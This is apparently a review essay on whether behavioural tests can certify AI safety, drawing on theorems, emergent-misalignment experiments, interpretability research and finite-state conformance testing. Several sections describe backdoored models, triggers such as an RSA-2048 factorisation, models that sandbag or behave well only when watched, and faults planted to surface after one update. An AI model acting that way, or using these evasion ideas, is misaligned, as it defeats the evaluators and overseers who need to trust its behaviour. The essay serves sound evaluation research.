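Here *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the conversation before exchange *i*. The first factor is the probability that the test gives the model signal *z*, and the second is the probability that the tester sends input *o*ᵢ at that point. Neither depends on which hypothesis is true. The remaining factor is the probability of the model's response, which by the third assumption is the same under θ and θ′. The two hypotheses therefore give every history in *H*ᴇ the same probability. A set of results consists of such histories, or of scores computed from them, so it also has the same probability under both. A rule that uses only the results is therefore equally likely to select θ whether θ or θ′ is true.

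For example, suppose a suite consists of three requests for dangerous instructions. Under θ, the model refuses any such request 99% of the time. Under θ′, it refuses these three 99% of the time and all other such requests 10% of the time. The probability of three refusals is 0.99³, or about 0.97, under both hypotheses. An evaluator who ran the suite a thousand times would estimate the 99% rate very accurately and still have no reason to prefer θ over θ′.

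Santos-Grueiro concludes that passing a test suite identifies the class of hypotheses that fit the results, not a single hypothesis. Adding tests can shrink this class, but it can still contain both safe and unsafe models as long as some histories remain untested and nothing else determines what the model does in them.

The proof is short because the third assumption, that the two hypotheses agree on every test, contains nearly the whole conclusion that the tests can't separate them. The proof doesn't use the second assumption. For example, an adding network that fails only when the first number is 777,777 and a network that never fails would satisfy the third assumption for any thousand sums whose first number isn't 777,777, although neither network can recognise a test. If a model can recognise tests, we have more reason to expect the difference to appear on inputs that testers don't try.

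The theorem applies when nothing else constrains what the model does outside the tests, and Santos-Grueiro says that it "is not intended as a universal impossibility result". If the only hypotheses considered were very simple, such as policies that cannot use context, a finite test might identify the right one.

For any finite suite that leaves something out, the theorem allows a pair of hypotheses that the suite cannot separate, but a different suite might separate them. For example, a suite that included 777,777 + 5 would separate the two adding networks. The theorem therefore does not imply that there is a fact about a model's outputs that no suite can capture.

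### Whether training produces such models

The theorem leaves open whether training produces models that look safe on the tests and behave badly elsewhere. One reason to doubt that it does is that training may favour simple solutions, and a model that behaves well only in certain contexts needs extra machinery. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples was enough to teach a small model to respond differently depending on whether its instructions mentioned an evaluation. But those examples explicitly taught this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a model would learn it without being taught.

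Better evidence comes from experiments in which nobody set out to train a switch. Researchers had already found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in other areas. A model they trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Developers have tried to prevent it by mixing bad examples with good ones, or by training on good examples afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether these remedies remove the problem or only hide it.

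In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were harmless. The researchers then asked the model general questions and collected 100 answers to each. It gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck or when told that the user was bored on a road trip. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model did as well on a standard test of truthfulness as it had before the training.

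The effect was larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the same kind of general questions. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when the prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembled the training examples, the rate was 25%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%. Even after further training on up to 10,000 good examples, the model could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained hints of code.

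Fine-tuning may cause misalignment even without bad examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four small open models on examples of good behaviour increased misalignment in the domain of those examples, but mostly not in other domains. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of privacy questions after training on privacy examples, compared with 13% after training on safety examples. A general alignment test could easily miss such a localised effect.

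These results make the theorem's third assumption plausible for real models, with some reservations. Dubiński and colleagues describe their setup as small-scale and artificial, but note that real training data also mixes a few bad examples with many good ones. In both sets of experiments, the researchers found the misbehaviour using behavioural tests, but they knew which prompts to try because they knew what was in the training data. An outside auditor without that knowledge would have had no particular reason to mention a fishing trip in a prompt.

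### Whether better benchmarks could show how a model works

All the hidden faults described so far would appear in the model's outputs if the tester sent the right prompt. Konigsberg (2026) goes further in *Beyond Behavior*, arguing that no improvement in benchmarks will show whether a system reasons or understands.

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. Konigsberg sees this as a decision to count only behaviour as evidence, which AI researchers have inherited. Psychologists such as Skinner restricted their field in a similar way for about half a century, which left them unable to explain, for instance, how children form plurals of made-up words.

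Different mechanisms can produce the same output. A model could, for example, answer a maths problem correctly by solving it from general principles, recalling a nearly identical problem from the training data, or exploiting a clue in the wording of the question. A benchmark records the answer but not which mechanism produced it. Konigsberg thinks this is true of any test that observes only inputs and outputs, however good the questions are.

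A score of 86% on MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 academic subjects, measures a model's performance. The score is supposed to indicate whether the model understands language, but the claim that it does needs evidence of its own.

But Konigsberg's main example of the limits of benchmarks undermines the stronger conclusion. In 2023, researchers tested GPT-3.5 and other models of the time on school maths problems, then added an irrelevant sentence to each problem, such as a mention of 15 books on a shelf in a question about the price of apples. The correct answers did not change, but in some conditions scores fell by more than 20 percentage points. This suggests that the models had relied partly on surface features of the problems. Konigsberg describes the experiment as a step outside the behavioural framework, but the researchers only sent prompts and scored the answers, so it was a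 behavioural evaluation that gave them evidence about the mechanism.

The psychological research that Konigsberg presents as an example to follow also relied on behaviour. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both depicted the same object at different angles. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees of difference, as if they were rotating the object in their heads. The researchers inferred the rotation from response times, without observing it directly, because rival theories gave no reason to expect that pattern.

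Konigsberg recommends similar tests for AI. To find out whether a model memorises or reasons, an evaluator could give it problems of a familiar type with new content, and problems of a new type with familiar content. A model that reasons from principles should do better on the first set, and one that memorises should do better on the second. The theory about mechanisms determines which problems to include, but the evidence still consists of inputs and outputs.

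The remaining case is two mechanisms that give the same output for every possible input, as the column-by-column adder and the complete table of sums do. Konigsberg is right that no benchmark could tell these apart, but on the behavioural view the difference is not an observable implication for people who only use the model. Konigsberg argues that mechanisms matter in practice because they generalise differently. A diagnostic tool that reasons about symptoms might cope with a combination that is not in the medical literature, while one that matches patients to past cases might not. But if the two tools give different diagnoses for such a patient, a test that includes that patient can tell them apart.

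### Two identical models that an update separates

The behavioural reply depends on the model staying the same, but developers often update their models. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that two networks can give the same output for every input and yet behave very differently after one further training step.

For example, suppose a network multiplies its input *x* by one weight, *w*₁, and then by another, *w*₂. It returns *x* whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two versions. But they respond differently to one step of training on an example where the input is 1 and the correct output is 2. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, and the effect of *w*₂ depends on the size of *w*₁. With half the squared error as the measure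 and a step size of 0.1, the first version's weights both become 1.1, and its output for an input of 1 rises from 1 to 1.21. The second version's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, and its output rises from 1 to about 11.

The general proof applies the same trick to matrices. Bakman and colleagues take two successive layers with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, choose an invertible matrix *A*, and replace *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹. Since *A*⁻¹*A* cancels, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but its response to training changes. With enough spare weights, they can choose *A* so that one update on a given set of harmless data makes the network give a particular forbidden answer. They conclude that no amount of black-box testing can certify that a model will stay safe after an update. The number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way grows in proportion to its number of spare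 weights.

Bakman and colleagues also produced the effect in language models. They trained the models both to behave well before any further training and to behave badly after one training step on unrelated harmless data. The models passed standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, then failed after a single harmless update.

The behavioural reply therefore holds only for a model that nobody will ever modify. If the owner updates the model, a difference that appeared in no output before the update can have serious, observable consequences. A tester could update a copy of the model and run the suite again, but that requires the ability to train it, and the result would apply only to the update the tester tried. The experiments, like Santos-Grueiro's, deliberately trained the fault into the model, and Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training would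 ever produce it. In the tiny network, anyone who could read the two weights would see the difference immediately.

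## The view that evidence from inside the model must be part of evaluation

A large model has billions of weights, so nobody can find such a difference by reading them, but researchers can study the computations the weights carry out. People who want this internal evidence to count in evaluation would keep test suites. They argue that evaluators need to know something about how a model produces its outputs before they can say much about its behaviour on untested inputs.

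Barez and colleagues list several weaknesses of relying on behavioural tests alone. A single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score, and models often reach the top of a benchmark long before they have the wider ability it was meant to measure. Evaluators can deal with both problems by writing new and harder questions. But questions do not help a developer remove one dangerous piece of knowledge from a model without damaging the rest. The developer may have to find where the model stores that knowledge, though evaluators can use questions afterwards to check whether the removal worked.

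### Why capabilities are easier to test than intentions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made an early case for internal evidence in two essays, *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) and *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). He distinguished capabilities evaluations from alignment evaluations. A capabilities evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to other computers. An alignment evaluation tests when it would try, for instance whether it would ever attempt to talk people out of shutting it down.

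A model that recognises a test could cheat on either kind, but testers have a remedy when they are measuring capabilities. Suppose a model knows a great deal about biological weapons but deliberately answers questions about them badly. Testers can randomly split a set of multiple-choice questions on the subject, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Each wrong answer during training pushes the weights towards right answers, so the training should stop the model from hiding what it knows.

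The same remedy fails for alignment. A model that behaves well only because it expects to be watched already gives the responses that training rewards, so training has nothing to correct. If testers instead trained the model to behave badly, they would learn that it can, but not whether it would have done so unprompted. Hubinger set out the assumption that each kind of evaluation needs:

| Kind of evaluation | What testers must assume | What it can measure |
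|---|---|---|
| Testing the model as it is | The model is not trying to game the test | Capabilities and alignment |
| Testing after reinforcement learning on the task | The model does not avoid the actions that would earn a reward | Mainly capabilities |
| Testing after training on examples of the task | The model does not interfere with its own training | Capabilities |
| Testing how well people understand the model | Unknown (he wrote "???") | Possibly alignment |

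Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, so it has nothing to reward if a model never succeeds. Training on examples does not have this weakness. To resist it, a model would have to arrange its own computation so that training could not change it as intended, and Hubinger thought this would be very hard until models were well beyond human ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives more ordinary reasons why training on examples might fail. A model may do a task best by methods unlike those in human demonstrations, or may need more examples than the testers have. Tests of capabilities are therefore less reliable than Hubinger suggested, but his contrast with alignment does not require them to be perfect.

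In 2023 Hubinger thought capabilities evaluations were mostly enough, because the models of that year could not cause a catastrophe even if they tried. He expected this to change.

### Testing the developer's understanding

Hubinger proposed evaluating how well a developer understands what sort of model it has trained and why training produced it. The required level of understanding would rise with the model's capabilities, which behavioural tests would still measure. He would accept any method of reaching that understanding, and said explicitly that he was not asking for a standard based on interpretability.

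He gave a practical reason for changing what evaluators test. Testers trying to detect deception in a finished model have to outwit a capable adversary, whereas a developer who prevents deception from arising may never face one. If regulators defined safety as passing behavioural tests, developers might have little incentive to work on prevention.

The difficulty is how anyone could prove that they understand a model. Hubinger considered three candidates and found each of them insufficient:

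- Causal scrubbing replaces the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model still behaves in the same way. An explanation that treats the whole model as relevant would pass, because it leaves nothing to replace.
- In an auditing game, investigators use their tools to tell apart models that differ in known ways. The game measures how good the tools are, not how well anyone understands one particular model.
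- Developers could predict how the model will behave on new tasks. But they might do this by training a similar model and watching it, which requires no understanding.

Success in predicting a model's behaviour on tasks that testers can set may not carry over to the cases they worry about most. For example, a model might betray its developers only after seeing proof that it was not in a test. The factors of RSA-2048, a number too large to factor with known methods, could serve as that proof because testers could not fake them.

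In comments on the essay, Hubinger added that the standard would have to cover the worst case. An explanation that holds on average over a narrow range of inputs has the same weakness as a behavioural test over that range. He suggested starting with a weaker requirement, that developers explain each failure after it happened. He left the full standard as an open problem.

### Three uses for interpretation

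Lee and colleagues offer part of an answer by proposing standards for claims about a model's internals. They describe three ways interpretation could contribute to evaluation, with a standard for each.

Interpretation could help developers repair known faults, provided its claims are falsifiable. One example is a concept bottleneck model, which must first identify concepts chosen by experts and then base its answer on them. In one study, such a model assessed arthritis in knee X-rays, and its performance improved significantly when experts corrected the concepts it had identified. A developer who can state which concept caused an error can change that concept and see whether the error goes away.

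Interpretation could also detect a faulty mechanism behind a correct output, provided its findings are reproducible. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender and the English sentence doesn't specify one, so the translation is acceptable. But the model may have chosen the masculine because it associates doctors with men, and this one output does not show whether it did.

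Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes a model to write the masculine "el", but the men and the doctors in their data are the same people. The neuron could be detecting doctors, in which case the model is biased, or men, in which case the model is following Spanish grammar. Testing sentences about female doctors and male cooks would help distinguish these explanations. Results from the original data alone could not justify either conclusion.

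Behavioural tests have left a similar ambiguity in practice. In natural language inference, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers found that some popular datasets let models guess the answer from only one of the sentences. Later work showed that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on this shortcut, so the flaw in the datasets did not show how any particular model worked.

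The remaining use of internal evidence is to predict failures before anyone has seen them. If nobody had thought of gender bias in translation, researchers might still notice that a model's representations of profession and gender overlapped, and write test sentences in which the usual association fails. This example is hypothetical, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the geometry of representations can be consistent with several explanations of the same failure. They would require researchers to specify in advance a quantity that predicts when the model will fail.

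They then score four families of methods against the three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, corresponds to a concept. The features it finds depend on the text used to train it. In one case, a refusal feature that researchers had found in chats did not carry over to ordinary web text. Attention maps show which earlier words the model drew on. They may help a researcher's intuition but rarely lead to a claim that a test could refute.

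Lee and colleagues based the scores on their own judgement, not on an experiment, and no method meets all three standards. They therefore argue that interpretation could become a form of evaluation if its methods improved, but by their scoring none of these four is ready.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask which explanations belong to the field at all. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that looks for the causes of a model's behaviour in its internal computations. They give four conditions for a valid explanation, which are easiest to see from explanations of an adding network that fail them:

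- **It concerns the model itself**, not the software around it. "The assistant adds correctly because it calls a calculator" describes the larger system.
- **It refers to things that really exist in the network**, a condition they call "ontic". "It adds as if it got tired" might help someone predict mistakes, but nothing in the network corresponds to tiredness.
- **It is causal and mechanistic**, following the steps from input to output without gaps. "Errors are more common with longer numbers" reports only a correlation.
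- **It is falsifiable.** "Every part of the network contributes somehow" fits almost any result.

An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adds grounds for choosing between valid explanations, such as whether an explanation fits data that researchers did not have when they devised it. Such grounds are needed because two research teams have produced apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model.

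Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state an assumption behind the whole programme, that people can understand the concepts a model uses. If models rely heavily on concepts that nobody can grasp, interpretability may fail however good its methods are. They offer the assumption as a conjecture, without arguing for it.

### Anticipating new situations

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that testing a system on every input is usually infeasible, so safety in high-stakes uses also requires knowing the system's functional organisation, meaning which components do what and how they work together. Biologists study organisms this way, by dividing a function into smaller ones, locating the parts responsible and intervening on them.

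Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook write that researchers could not have foreseen this through ordinary reliability testing. By studying the model's internals, researchers found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in other images.

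Sticking a label on an apple is a simple behavioural test that anyone could have run, but the neurons gave researchers a reason to expect the same mistake with other objects and other words. Quirke and Barez's account of the small adding network helped them in the same way, by giving them a reason to try 445 + 555.

Kästner and Crook's evidence that such accounts can be right comes from their main case study, research on the image classifier InceptionV1. Chris Olah and colleagues found a group of neurons that appeared to detect curves. The neurons might have been responding only to a few particular curved objects, so the researchers tested them on artificial images and found that they responded to curves whatever the colour or filling. One of the researchers then built a curve detector by hand, setting its weights according to their account of how the circuit worked, and it responded to images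 much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, because a wrong account would probably not have produced a working copy.

However, the circuit involves about 50,000 weights, and a language model may have billions. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers look for recurring patterns and need not explain every weight, and that findings about one model may carry over to others. They concede that the work takes a lot of resources and will not precisely predict everything a system does in society. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of behavioural tests, raises an objection that matters more for evaluation. It accepts that internal analysis can support strong causal claims within a system, but argues that these are hard to turn into general descriptions of behaviour across different settings. Nobody has traced the full connection in a large model between simple mechanisms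 like curve detection and behaviour like refusing a dangerous request.

### Removing part of an adding network

Claims about functional organisation also imply what would happen if someone removed or altered a component, which an ordinary test suite never checks.

Suppose researchers suspect that, in a network that adds four-digit numbers, one part adds the carried one. The network gets every sum right, which is consistent with this hypothesis but equally consistent with the part doing all the addition or none of it. The researchers switch the part off and test the network on 3,274 + 1,518, where the last column produces a carry, and 3,271 + 1,518, where no column does.

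| Hypothesis about the part | Answer to 3,274 + 1,518 with the part off | Answer to 3,271 + 1,518 with the part off |
|---|---|---|
| It adds the carried one | 4,782 (tens digit too low by one) | 4,789 (correct) |
| It adds the digits in every column | Wrong in most or all digits | Wrong in most or all digits |
| It plays no part in addition | 4,792 (correct) | 4,789 (correct) |

The carrying hypothesis is the easiest to disprove, since it predicts which digit will be wrong, by how much and in which sums. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) reports almost exactly this experiment on a network trained to add four-digit numbers. When the researchers removed the network's final processing block, every digit that needed a carried 1 was wrong, and adding the 1 by hand corrected them all. If the block had also been adding the columns, adding 1 could not have corrected every answer.

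*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. If removing a component changes the output, the component is relevant, but many accounts of what it does could explain the change. To establish its role, researchers should state the operation they think it performs and predict where the effect should appear, what should change and what should stay the same. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary result of this type from language models, in which a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering it will change behaviour.

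The row for a part that plays no role in doing addition needs more care, because a network may compensate for a missing component. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on songbirds. A zebra finch immediately stops singing normally when researchers temporarily silence a certain region of its brain, but its song recovers after permanent damage to that region. In language models, later components can partly make up for a removed component, by an amount that varies with the input. An unchanged answer may therefore mean that the part does nothing or that another part took over.

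Researchers can distinguish these by removing several parts together. In mice preparing to move, neurons on both sides of the brain hold the plan. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. This suggested that each side could maintain the plan and restore the other.

Quirke and colleagues found similar redundancy in their adding networks, where no single component was necessary for handling carries. They therefore also ran the test in reverse. In a network that adds five-digit numbers, they kept the 48 of its 152 components that were useful according to their account, and replaced the activations of the rest with average values. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when the 48 components were chosen at random.

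The 94% fell to 62% under a harsher test, in which the researchers replaced the other activations with values taken from different sums. Results like these depend on the method of intervention as well as the network. The account also failed in a network that both added and subtracted eight-digit numbers, where the components in the account preserved only 19% of accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer, and Quirke and colleagues then had to find what they had missed.

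### Whether this is behavioural testing after all

In nearly all these experiments, researchers checked their predictions against the network's answers, so someone who thinks behavioural tests are enough could object that interventions are just behavioural tests of an altered model.

The objection is right that outputs supply much of the evidence, but here each output is combined with a known change to the internals, which a tester who can only send prompts cannot make. Interventions can also tell apart networks that no prompt could, such as the column-by-column adder and the stored table of sums. Switching off the adder's carrying component would make a whole class of sums wrong in a regular way, while deleting an entry from the table would make only one sum wrong.

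Some predictions concern a model's internal activations rather than its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. If, according to an explanation of a network that does addition, the first layer computes which columns produce a carry, researchers can check this by recording that layer's activations, whatever answer the network gives.

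A better version of the objection is that a safety evaluator wants to know what the intact model will do, and nobody will use an adding network with its carrying component removed. Interventions matter to the evaluator only indirectly, because they test explanations, and a good explanation supports predictions about untried prompts. An ordinary test can check any of those predictions by sending the prompt, so internal evidence mainly helps the evaluator decide which prompts to send and what to believe about the rest.

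How much we can conclude about untested inputs from an explanation of a network's internals depends on how complete the explanation is. A network that gave wrong sums only when the first number was 777,777 would fail on one pair in a million. An explanation that preserved 94% of the network's accuracy could omit the component responsible for that fault without any visible difference in the researchers' results. This is why Hubinger wanted a guarantee for the worst case. None of the experiments on adding networks provides one.

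## What finite testing can settle when something is known about the structure

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have known how to get a worst-case guarantee from a finite set of tests, but the guarantee holds only if the tester already knows something about the machine's structure.

### Moore's sealed machines

Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* describes thought experiments in which an experimenter can send inputs to a device and watch its outputs but cannot open it. The device is a finite state machine, meaning that it is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Its current state and the next input determine its output and its next state.

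*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses a turnstile as an example. The turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin unlocks it without any visible response. A push does nothing if the turnstile is locked, but lets the person through if it is unlocked. We assume that it then locks again.

Suppose a tester has this description, called the specification, and wants to know whether an actual turnstile matches it. If the turnstile could have any number of states, no finite set of tests can settle this. If the longest test has 50 inputs, a turnstile that works for 50 inputs and then jams will pass every test. Longer tests would still miss a turnstile that jams later. Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes the same limit on testing for language models.

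But the jamming turnstile has to count its inputs, which takes a separate state for each number, so a tester who knows that the turnstile being tested has at most ten states can rule it out. Moore showed that if two machines with at most *m* states each differ, they respond differently to some sequence of at most 2*m* − 1 inputs. A tester who can reset the device between tests can therefore run every sequence of that length. A device that passes them all matches the specification on sequences of any length.

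### A complete test suite for a turnstile

Running every sequence is wasteful. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 independently found a much shorter suite, now known as the W-method. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe how to build it. Each test joins three pieces:

- **A way in.** The tester chooses a set of input sequences, called a state cover, that together reach every state in the specification. For the turnstile, these are the empty sequence, which leaves it locked, and "coin", which unlocks it.
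- **A stretch of arbitrary inputs.** If the real device may have up to *k* more states than the specification, the tester tries every sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs here.
- **A check on the state.** The tester ends with sequences that distinguish any two states of the specification. For the turnstile, one push is enough.

If the turnstile has at most two states, *k* is 0 and the middle piece is nothing, a coin or a push. Some of the resulting tests are duplicates or the beginnings of longer tests. Without these, three remain: push-push, coin-coin-push and coin-push-push.

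These three tests are a proof. If the device passes, the states that the cover reaches must all be different, because they respond differently to the final check. At most *k* other states are left, each at most *k* inputs away from a state that the cover reaches, so the cover followed by up to *k* further inputs reaches every state of the device. Adding one more input tests every possible move out of every state, and the final check shows whether each move led to the right state.

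The guarantee fails if the device has more states than the tester allowed for. Consider a turnstile with three states, which remembers a second coin and lets two people through:

| Test | Correct response to each input | Response of the three-state turnstile |
|---|---|---|
| Push, push | Locked, locked | Locked, locked |
| Coin, coin, push | Nothing, nothing, open | Nothing, nothing, open |
| Coin, push, push | Nothing, open, locked | Nothing, open, locked |
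| Coin, coin, push, push | Nothing, nothing, open, locked | Nothing, nothing, open, open |

The three-state turnstile passes the first three tests, which make up the whole suite for *k* = 0. The fourth test belongs to the suite for *k* = 1, which has six tests and would catch any faulty turnstile with up to three states.

No test in either suite can show how many states the turnstile has, so that information has to come from elsewhere. If an engineer opened the turnstile and found a controller with two bits of memory, they would know it had at most four states. The twelve tests in the suite for *k* = 2 would then establish how it responds to every sequence of coins and pushes, which neither the inspection nor the tests could establish alone.

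### Combination locks

Each extra state multiplies the number of tests in a suite by the number of possible inputs. The turnstile has two inputs, so its suites double from three tests to six to twelve. A language model reads tokens from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so allowing three extra states would multiply its suite by 100,000³, or 10^15.

Moore's example of a combination lock shows why no method can avoid this much testing. Suppose the specification describes a device that refuses every token, which takes only one state. The real device does the same unless it receives four particular tokens in a row, in which case it opens. It needs four states to track whether it has received none, one, two or three of the right tokens, three more than the specification.

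There are 10^20 possible combinations, and any that the tester leaves out could be the right one. Each token the tester sends can complete at most one combination, so testing them all takes at least 10^20 tokens. At a billion tokens a second, this would take more than 3,000 years. The adding network that fails when the first number is 777,777 is also a combination lock, but six digits allow only a million combinations, and a tester can try them all.

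A language model might contain such a lock in the form of a trigger, an input feature that switches the model to a different behaviour. Recognising four particular tokens would take up a tiny part of a network with billions of weights, so knowing the model's size does not rule out a trigger.

Vaandrager and Melse think that testers can rarely justify a small limit on the number of extra states even for ordinary software, since each yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. They propose assuming instead that every state of the device is within *k* inputs of a state that the cover reaches, however many states there are. They prove that the W-method and several related methods already give a complete suite for this larger class. The six turnstile tests, for instance, cover certain machines with up to five states. This helps with devices that have many shallow faults, but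 not with the lock, whose last state is three correct tokens away from the start.

The method is hard to apply to a language model for two further reasons. If we treat the model as a machine that reads one token at a time, its state has to reflect everything it has read, so after 20 tokens it could be in any of up to 10^100 states. The tester also needs a specification that gives the right response to every sequence. Such a specification is easy to write for a rule like "never print this password", but nobody has one for giving good medical advice.

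The method is useful here mainly as an example of how to state a conclusion. Testers in this field use the term "fault domain" for the set of machines they consider possible, and they call a test suite complete only relative to that domain. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the device. Critics of behavioural testing want AI evaluators to state their premises just as openly.

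### Whether a network's outputs determine its weights

A neural network's developer knows more about it than a limit on its number of states. The developer also knows the architecture, which is the formula that turns inputs and weights into outputs, and is unsure only about the effect of the particular weights. Knowing the formula can let the same tests settle much more. For example, two points determine a curve that is known to be a straight line, but reveal almost nothing about one that could have any shape.

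Mathematicians first asked whether a network's outputs for all inputs determine its weights. The outputs never determine the weights completely, because some changes to the weights cancel out. In a simple network, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies an activation function to the total. Listing the neurons of a layer in a different order doesn't change the output. If the activation function is tanh, for which tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*), reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a neuron doesn't change it either.

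According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), Héctor Sussmann in 1992 and Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel in 1993 established that for tanh networks, under known conditions, the only changes that leave the outputs the same are reordering neurons and flipping certain signs. Fefferman's fuller treatment of 1994 gave conditions under which the outputs determine even the number of layers and neurons, so two networks that meet those conditions and agree on every input can differ only in these ways.

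Many networks use ReLU instead, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Here one can multiply the weights into a neuron by ten and divide the weights out of it by ten, much as in the two-weight network from Bakman and colleagues. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that the outputs often determine the rest of the structure. But there are exceptions, and *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) includes a small one. These two networks each have two inputs and three neurons:

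*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2) + ReLU(−*x*₁ − 1) + ReLU(−*x*₂ − 1) − 6

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(−*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2) + ReLU(*x*₁ + 1) + ReLU(*x*₂ + 1) − 10

Since ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = *x*, the two formulas give the same result for all inputs. For example, both networks return −6 when both inputs are 0, but the three neurons in *f* are then all 0, while those in *g* have the values 2, 1 and 1. No reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other, so a claim about which neurons are active can be true of one and false of the other even though no behavioural test could distinguish them.

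Recent work extends these results to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. An attention layer has several heads, each of which gives some earlier tokens more weight than others. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved that outputs determine a simplified form of a single head's weights, unless the head contributes nothing. They also found that when there are several heads, outputs can't always determine how much each one contributes. If two heads weight the tokens identically, only the sum of their contributions affects the output, so the split could be 30% and 70%, or half each.

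Kim and Kim (2026) showed in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* that this is nearly the only ambiguity in a single layer of this kind. Once we merge heads that weight tokens identically and drop any that cancel out, the outputs determine the remaining heads, apart from their order.

Real transformers also encode word order, and Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out how this affects what outputs can reveal about the structure. Each attention head multiplies two weight matrices together, so a change to one can cancel a change to the other. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, places a rotation between the two matrices. Far fewer changes then cancel, so the outputs determine more of the structure. The result holds for all but a negligible share of possible weights.

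Outputs also constrain the last activations of a complete language model. The formula for token probabilities implies that, for any two tokens *i* and *j*,

log(*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ) = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ) · *h* + *b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ

If two models give the same probabilities on every prompt, the left side is the same for both. Provided that the lists *w* differ from token to token in enough directions, we can solve for either model's *h* in terms of the other's. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that one *h* is always the other multiplied by a fixed matrix, plus a fixed vector. A linear probe that reads some property from the last layer of one model must therefore have a counterpart that works on the other. The argument does not cover the earlier layers, where the two models might compute quite differently.

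These theorems require conditions that an ordinary evaluator cannot meet. Kim and Kim, for example, assume that the tester knows the number of heads, sees exact numerical outputs and can feed the layer any list of numbers, whereas a user can send only tokens. They also show that small errors in the outputs can cause large errors in the recovered weights, and that there is no general limit on the size of those errors. Bhattamishra and colleagues report that attempts to recover the weights of commercial language models have yielded only limited information, such as the width of the model and some of its outer weights.

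### How many inputs it takes

An evaluator needs to know what a network will do on untested inputs, which doesn't always require recovering its weights. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove that for a large class of networks a finite number of inputs is enough. For almost any choice of 2*q* + 1 inputs, where *q* is the number of weights, any two networks with the same architecture that give exactly the same outputs on those inputs give the same outputs on all inputs.

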